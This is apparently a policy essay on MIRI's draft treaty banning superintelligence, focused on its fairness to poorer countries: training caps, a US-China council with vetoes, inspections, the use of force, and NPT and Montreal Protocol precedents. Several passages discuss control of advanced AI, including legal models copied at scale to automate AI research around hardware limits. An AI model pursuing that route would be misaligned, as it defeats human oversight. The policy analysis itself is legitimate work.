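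But Latam-GPT also gave engineers in the region experience of training a large model, and the right to science includes taking part in research as well as using the results. Florez warns that whoever owns the models will capture the productivity gains while everyone else pays rent. A country that only supplies data for foreign models is close to the position Danish fears.

The research limits might do more damage than the training cap. Rich companies can afford expensive chips and inefficient algorithms, but a university in Dakar or Dhaka may not be able to. Cheaper training, chips that use less electricity, and ways of pooling small computers in different cities would especially help poorer countries, and the draft restricts all three. Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for these restrictions. Whatever makes AI cheaper for a university also makes it cheaper for someone secretly building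 a superintelligence. They hope the restrictions will do little harm outside AI, but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within it.

MIRI also acknowledges that a cap set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". The amount lost depends partly on when the treaty takes effect. Developers could keep using approved algorithms that already existed at that point, so a model trained at the cap in 2027 would be better than one trained at the cap in 2025. A later treaty would therefore leave poorer countries with better legal models, unless negotiators lowered the cap to compensate.

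### An advantage for whoever got there first

By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the draft treaty, people could keep using these and any others finished before it took effect, but nobody could train a new general-purpose model on that scale without an exemption. An American company could keep selling access to a model it had built before the treaty, while a Kenyan company that had no chance to build one by then would not be allowed to do so under the same rule.

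A ban could give the owners of private models years of income with little new competition. Open-weight models would limit what the owners could charge, since anyone with the hardware could run one instead. But the best private models would have no open-weight equivalent, and a school system that depended on one would have little bargaining power if the price rose.

A ban would also stop the leading AI companies, which would otherwise keep moving ahead, and countries like India might never catch up. Under a ban, Indian developers could at least work up to the cap while those companies were unable to advance. Whether a poorer country would prefer this to a growing gap probably depends on how much it benefits from the leaders' progress, and the comparison between Llama and Gemma suggests that it benefits quite a lot.

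### When using a model becomes dangerous

The draft lets people keep using old models because Scher and colleagues did not think the models of August 2025 could do much to bring superintelligence closer. They warn that this could change. Once using a model could cause a catastrophe or automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Otherwise, many copies of a legal model could look for better algorithms, which would make up for the limits on hardware.

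Models are much closer to that point in late 2026. METR found that they usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeed half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. AI research involves more than coding and optimisation, but they are a large part of it. A treaty written now might therefore not leave every existing model as freely available as the 2025 draft does.

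Scher and colleagues expect controls on use to be more invasive, but do not set them out in detail. Companies that provide AI over the internet could screen requests for signs of AI research, as many already screen for signs of biological weapons work. This screening would hardly affect a school using an AI maths tutor.

Open-weight models are harder to control because people can run many of them on fewer than 16 H100s, which inspectors would not monitor. Governments could respond by lowering the chip limit, perhaps to eight H100s, a figure Scher and colleagues mention, or by prohibiting possession of the most capable models. Either would hurt countries that had chosen open models to avoid depending on foreign companies, which is one reason the South Centre gives for supporting open models.

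Article VII could have a worse effect. If inspectors cannot establish that the chips at a site are being used only for permitted work, the owner has to switch them off. A clinic or school that relied on those chips would lose a service it already had, which is much harder to justify than the loss of a better model that nobody has built. Negotiators could reduce this danger by controlling only the models that can do advanced AI research, since tutoring, translation and tuberculosis screening don't need them.

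Scher and colleagues expect monitoring how AI is used to become harder and more expensive as models improve, and perhaps impossible. A government that mainly wants to protect its people's access to existing AI therefore has a reason to prefer an early treaty, even though waiting would leave it with better models.

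## Who would decide, who would enforce, and what poorer countries would receive

A government could agree that superintelligence must be delayed, and even accept limits on smaller models, but still refuse to sign MIRI's draft because of who would run the ban. Under the African Commission's reasoning in the Endorois case, that objection could be valid even if the ban had a good aim.

### Two governments, each with a veto

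Article III gives control to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would set policy and the budget, appoint the director-general and oversee the technical staff. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the staff's decisions. Other countries could join its discussions if invited, but could not vote. The draft allows the Council to add members but doesn't specify who may join or when. Scher and colleagues expect countries to negotiate for seats according to their bargaining power.

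This matters most when the two members disagree. Either the American or the Chinese inspector can refuse to approve a monitored training run, and the draft sets no deadline and doesn't require the inspector to give reasons. If a Kenyan company thought a refusal unfair, its government could complain under Article XI, but the Council would hear the complaint. American and Chinese companies would need the same two approvals, but their governments could retaliate by holding up each other's projects, which Kenya's government could not do.

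China's place on the Council would be hard to reconcile with its 2023 Initiative, which demanded equal rights and opposed exclusive groups. China might use its veto on behalf of developing countries, for example to stop the Council from lowering the training cap. But a veto can only block decisions, so if the American inspector refused to approve a Kenyan model, China could not overrule the refusal.

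MIRI gives two reasons for this design: the United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement would work without them, and each additional government whose consent is needed makes the treaty slower to change. The second reason is a good argument against giving more countries vetoes, but not against deciding by majority vote. If each member independently supported nine in ten proposals, two members would both support 81 per cent of them. Fifteen members would unanimously support only 21 per cent, but a majority of the fifteen would support almost all of them. The stronger objection to majority voting is that the United States and China could be outvoted, and might refuse to join on those terms.

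Another version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shares power much more widely but has the same training caps and permission to use force. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

| | Scher and colleagues | *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first, each with a veto | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by region, with no vetoes |
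| Role of all members | Review conference every three years | Yearly conference with one vote each, which sets policy and the budget |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Council consensus | Council majority |
| Monitored training | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Approved after 30 days without a reply, unless the agency asks for more time |
| Amendments | Council consensus | Every member must accept |
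| Regular budget | Council members pay | All members pay, on a scale based on UN dues |

The danger from superintelligence therefore doesn't require a two-country Council. The notes to the book's version acknowledge that this version requires governments to trust an international agency more, and that two countries would each give up less autonomy in a treaty between them. Poorer countries would also be better off in one respect under the two-country version, because they would pay nothing towards the regular budget.

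### Inspections and force

Under Article X, any member could ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a site where it suspects a violation. Both Council members would have to agree, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Any other country would have to open the site within 24 hours, but it could reject individual inspectors and would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

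The technical staff would pass everything they learned to the American and Chinese governments, but not to other members. This would include the training code that developers submit, so the governments of an Indian company's strongest competitors would see its methods. The book's version avoids this by keeping such information inside the agency unless it finds a violation.

Article VII would let the Council switch off chips remotely if it could not verify how their owners were using them. The article would also allow lighter physical checks at sites sensitive for national security, which would mostly benefit countries with large military data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that other countries may find this unfair.

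Article XII allows members to use force. A member with credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence, or was about to, could carry out a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. It would not need the Council's permission to use force. The target could be a member, a former member or a country that had never joined.

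The article requires any attack to be necessary and proportionate, and it forbids annexation and regime change. But the attacker would be the first to judge whether its attack met these conditions. The Council would review the attack afterwards, presumably by consensus, in which case the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Because of the draft's presumption about unauthorised training, even training a language model could in theory expose a country to attack, although bombing a university for training a chatbot would surely be disproportionate.

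MIRI wants the threat written down because it thinks an explicit threat deters better and is easier to limit. Governments already use force this way, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Members would at least have agreed to the rule, but a country outside the treaty would not have, and other states cannot sign away its rights. The draft appeals to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". States disagree about whether that covers an attack that hasn't begun, and treating the training of a model as an attack would stretch the article much further.

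### What members would get, and what outsiders would lose

Article VI gives countries a strong reason to join. Sales of AI chips between members would be presumed approved, while sales to non-members would be presumed denied. Members would also need authorisation to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in modern phones and laptops. A poor country could hardly manage without those, so its decision to join would not be entirely free. If the pressure broke international law, its government could cite the draft covenant's rule against coercion.

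Membership would not give a country the means to make its own chips. The Council would have to agree unanimously to each transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members. It could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips at a level that allows for replacements and "modest expansion". If negotiators divided that allowance in proportion to what countries already have, the present gap would become permanent. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) count about 260 data centres of all kinds in Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States.

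Members could keep using existing AI on monitored chips. Each would have a representative in the division that decides which research to restrict, though the Council could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure to attract members, and an appendix mentions pooled resources. But no article requires anyone to provide these benefits or share the best existing models, and none creates a fund.

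A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster larger than 16 H100s. MIRI is concerned that a country might otherwise stockpile chips as a member and then leave to build superintelligence. The same rule would make it hard for a country to leave if it had joined in return for help and never received it.

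### What developing countries have asked for

When governments debated AI at the UN in September 2026, many developing countries asked for the influence that Article III would deny them. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised the subject, up from five in 2022. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in making.

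*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa asked for an African stake in the rules and pointed to the continent's critical minerals. Congo's prime minister linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt and backed a proposed fund for capacity-building. Countries that supply these minerals may have more bargaining power than their computing capacity suggests.

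Developing countries' governments do not agree on how strict the rules should be. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) adds that he backed a China-led cooperation initiative. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models, and Nigeria's vice president refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". If these governments had votes on the Council, some might use them to loosen the limits.

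The United States and China, which would have to agree on all of these questions, also took opposing positions at the Security Council. The United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

Civil society groups have gone further than most governments in combining caution with fairness. In July 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two networks of such groups from developing countries, published a list of demands in *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that they want AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, which means guarding against serious harm before there is proof of it. They also call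 for a moratorium on selling and using systems such as spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons. The precautionary principle could also support a ban on superintelligence, though the groups do not ask for one.

The statement also invokes "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. It means that all countries share a duty, but richer ones must do more because they did more to cause the problem and can better afford to solve it. Both reasons apply to AI. The two networks say a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. On that basis, China should be among those that pay, even though it counts as a developing country in climate negotiations.

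A precautionary ban could not exempt any country, so any difference in countries' obligations would have to be in how much of the cost each one bears. Two older treaties offer possible models for this.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. In return, Article IV recognises the "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they respect the treaty's ban on spreading weapons. It also commits members to exchange equipment and knowledge, with consideration for the needs of developing regions. MIRI modelled the preamble of its draft agreement on this treaty's, but the draft contains nothing like Article IV.

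Governments still argue about what Article IV covers. Iran says its right includes enriching uranium, which the United States has disputed. The treaty doesn't mention enrichment, and the same centrifuges can produce fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. AI chips can also be used for either permitted or banned systems, so a general right to "peaceful AI" would invite the same dispute.

A numerical limit would make such a right much clearer. Members could have the right to use existing models and to train new ones with approved methods, up to the current cap. Inspectors would have to justify any refusal below the cap. But the technical staff would lose some discretion to stop a training run only because it worried them.

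A ban on superintelligence would be fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would have to stop building superintelligence along with everyone else. Under the treaty, the five recognized nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised only to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The United States and China would still keep their most capable existing models and their vetoes on the UN Security Council.

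India refused to join the nuclear treaty because it considered the treaty's division of countries into two classes discriminatory, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Scher and colleagues cite India and other countries that acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty as a reason for stricter enforcement. India's refusal is also a reason for fairer terms, since a ban meant to bind every country needs a country that large to join.

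### The ozone bargain

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did more for developing countries. Those that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply with the main limits. In 1990 governments agreed to create a fund, paid for by richer members, to cover developing countries' additional costs of complying. Developing countries got half the seats on the fund's governing committee. China and India joined the protocol only after that agreement, and every UN member has since joined.

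The protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. MIRI's rule on AI chips therefore has a precedent in a treaty that developing countries widely accept, though the restrictions on ordinary chips go well beyond that precedent.

Giving developing countries extra time to comply, as the ozone treaty did, would not work for superintelligence. Ozone damage was gradual, but a single superintelligence could kill everyone. A climate-style exemption would fail for the same reason.

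Poorer countries could still have more than 120 days to register their smaller clusters. A timetable in the draft's appendix already allows about two years for clusters with fewer than 100 H100s. A hundred H100s would have to run continuously for 117 days to reach the cap for new models, so a short delay in registering clusters of that size would carry little risk.

Funding would be easier to replicate. MIRI estimates that a training run at the cap would cost around $1 million, so a fund could pay for 50 a year with about $50 million, plus the cost of staff and data. That $50 million is less than 0.02 per cent of the $285.9 billion that Cai and Guan report for private investment in AI in the United States in 2025. The fund could pay for inspections, computing and trained staff, but it could not close the gap in internet access, which would cost trillions by Danish's estimate.

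Cai and Guan argue that the basis of inclusion is "not seats at the table but capability provision". A country does need engineers, because without them it would have to rely on somebody else's judgement of whether a model was safe, even if it had a vote. But it also needs the vote, because otherwise it could lose its chips through a decision it had no part in.

### Changes that would make the terms fairer

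Negotiators could adopt the book's fifteen-member Council but let the United States and China each veto any loosening of the limits. Neither could then block an inspection of itself, and governments that favour faster development could not end the ban if either objected. Decisions would take longer, and more officials would see secret intelligence. In an emergency, the director-general could still tighten the limits at once for 30 days, as both versions already allow.

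Inspectors could have 30 days to approve or refuse a training run. They would have to explain any refusal in writing, and the applicant could appeal to a panel that neither the United States nor China controls. If runs were approved automatically when inspectors missed the deadline, an overworked agency might let a dangerous one through. Limiting automatic approval to runs below 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the cap for new models, would reduce that risk.

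**Computing and models.** The joint statement calls for a global public computing facility, with a network of research centres that researchers from developing countries could use. MIRI wants AI chips kept in a small number of monitored sites. A few regional computing centres, paid for by richer members, could satisfy both proposals. The treaty could also require companies to offer their best pre-treaty models to poorer countries at cost, through monitored services rather than by publishing the parameters. The companies would lose income, and inspectors would have more users to watch for signs of AI research.

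**Force.** The treaty could require a vote of the larger Council before any attack, and the Security Council's authorisation before an attack on a non-member. These steps would take time, and a large data centre would leave much less of it than a small one. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100 chips could reach the training cap in under three hours, while 1,000 would need almost twelve days, although reaching the cap is not the same as building superintelligence. An emergency exception to these requirements could therefore be limited to the largest sites, few of which are in poorer countries.

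A country that withdrew from the ban could keep enough chips to run its hospitals and schools, but only as long as it let inspectors into the sites where it kept them. The remaining members would bear some risk that it expelled the inspectors later, which they could limit by capping the number of chips it kept.
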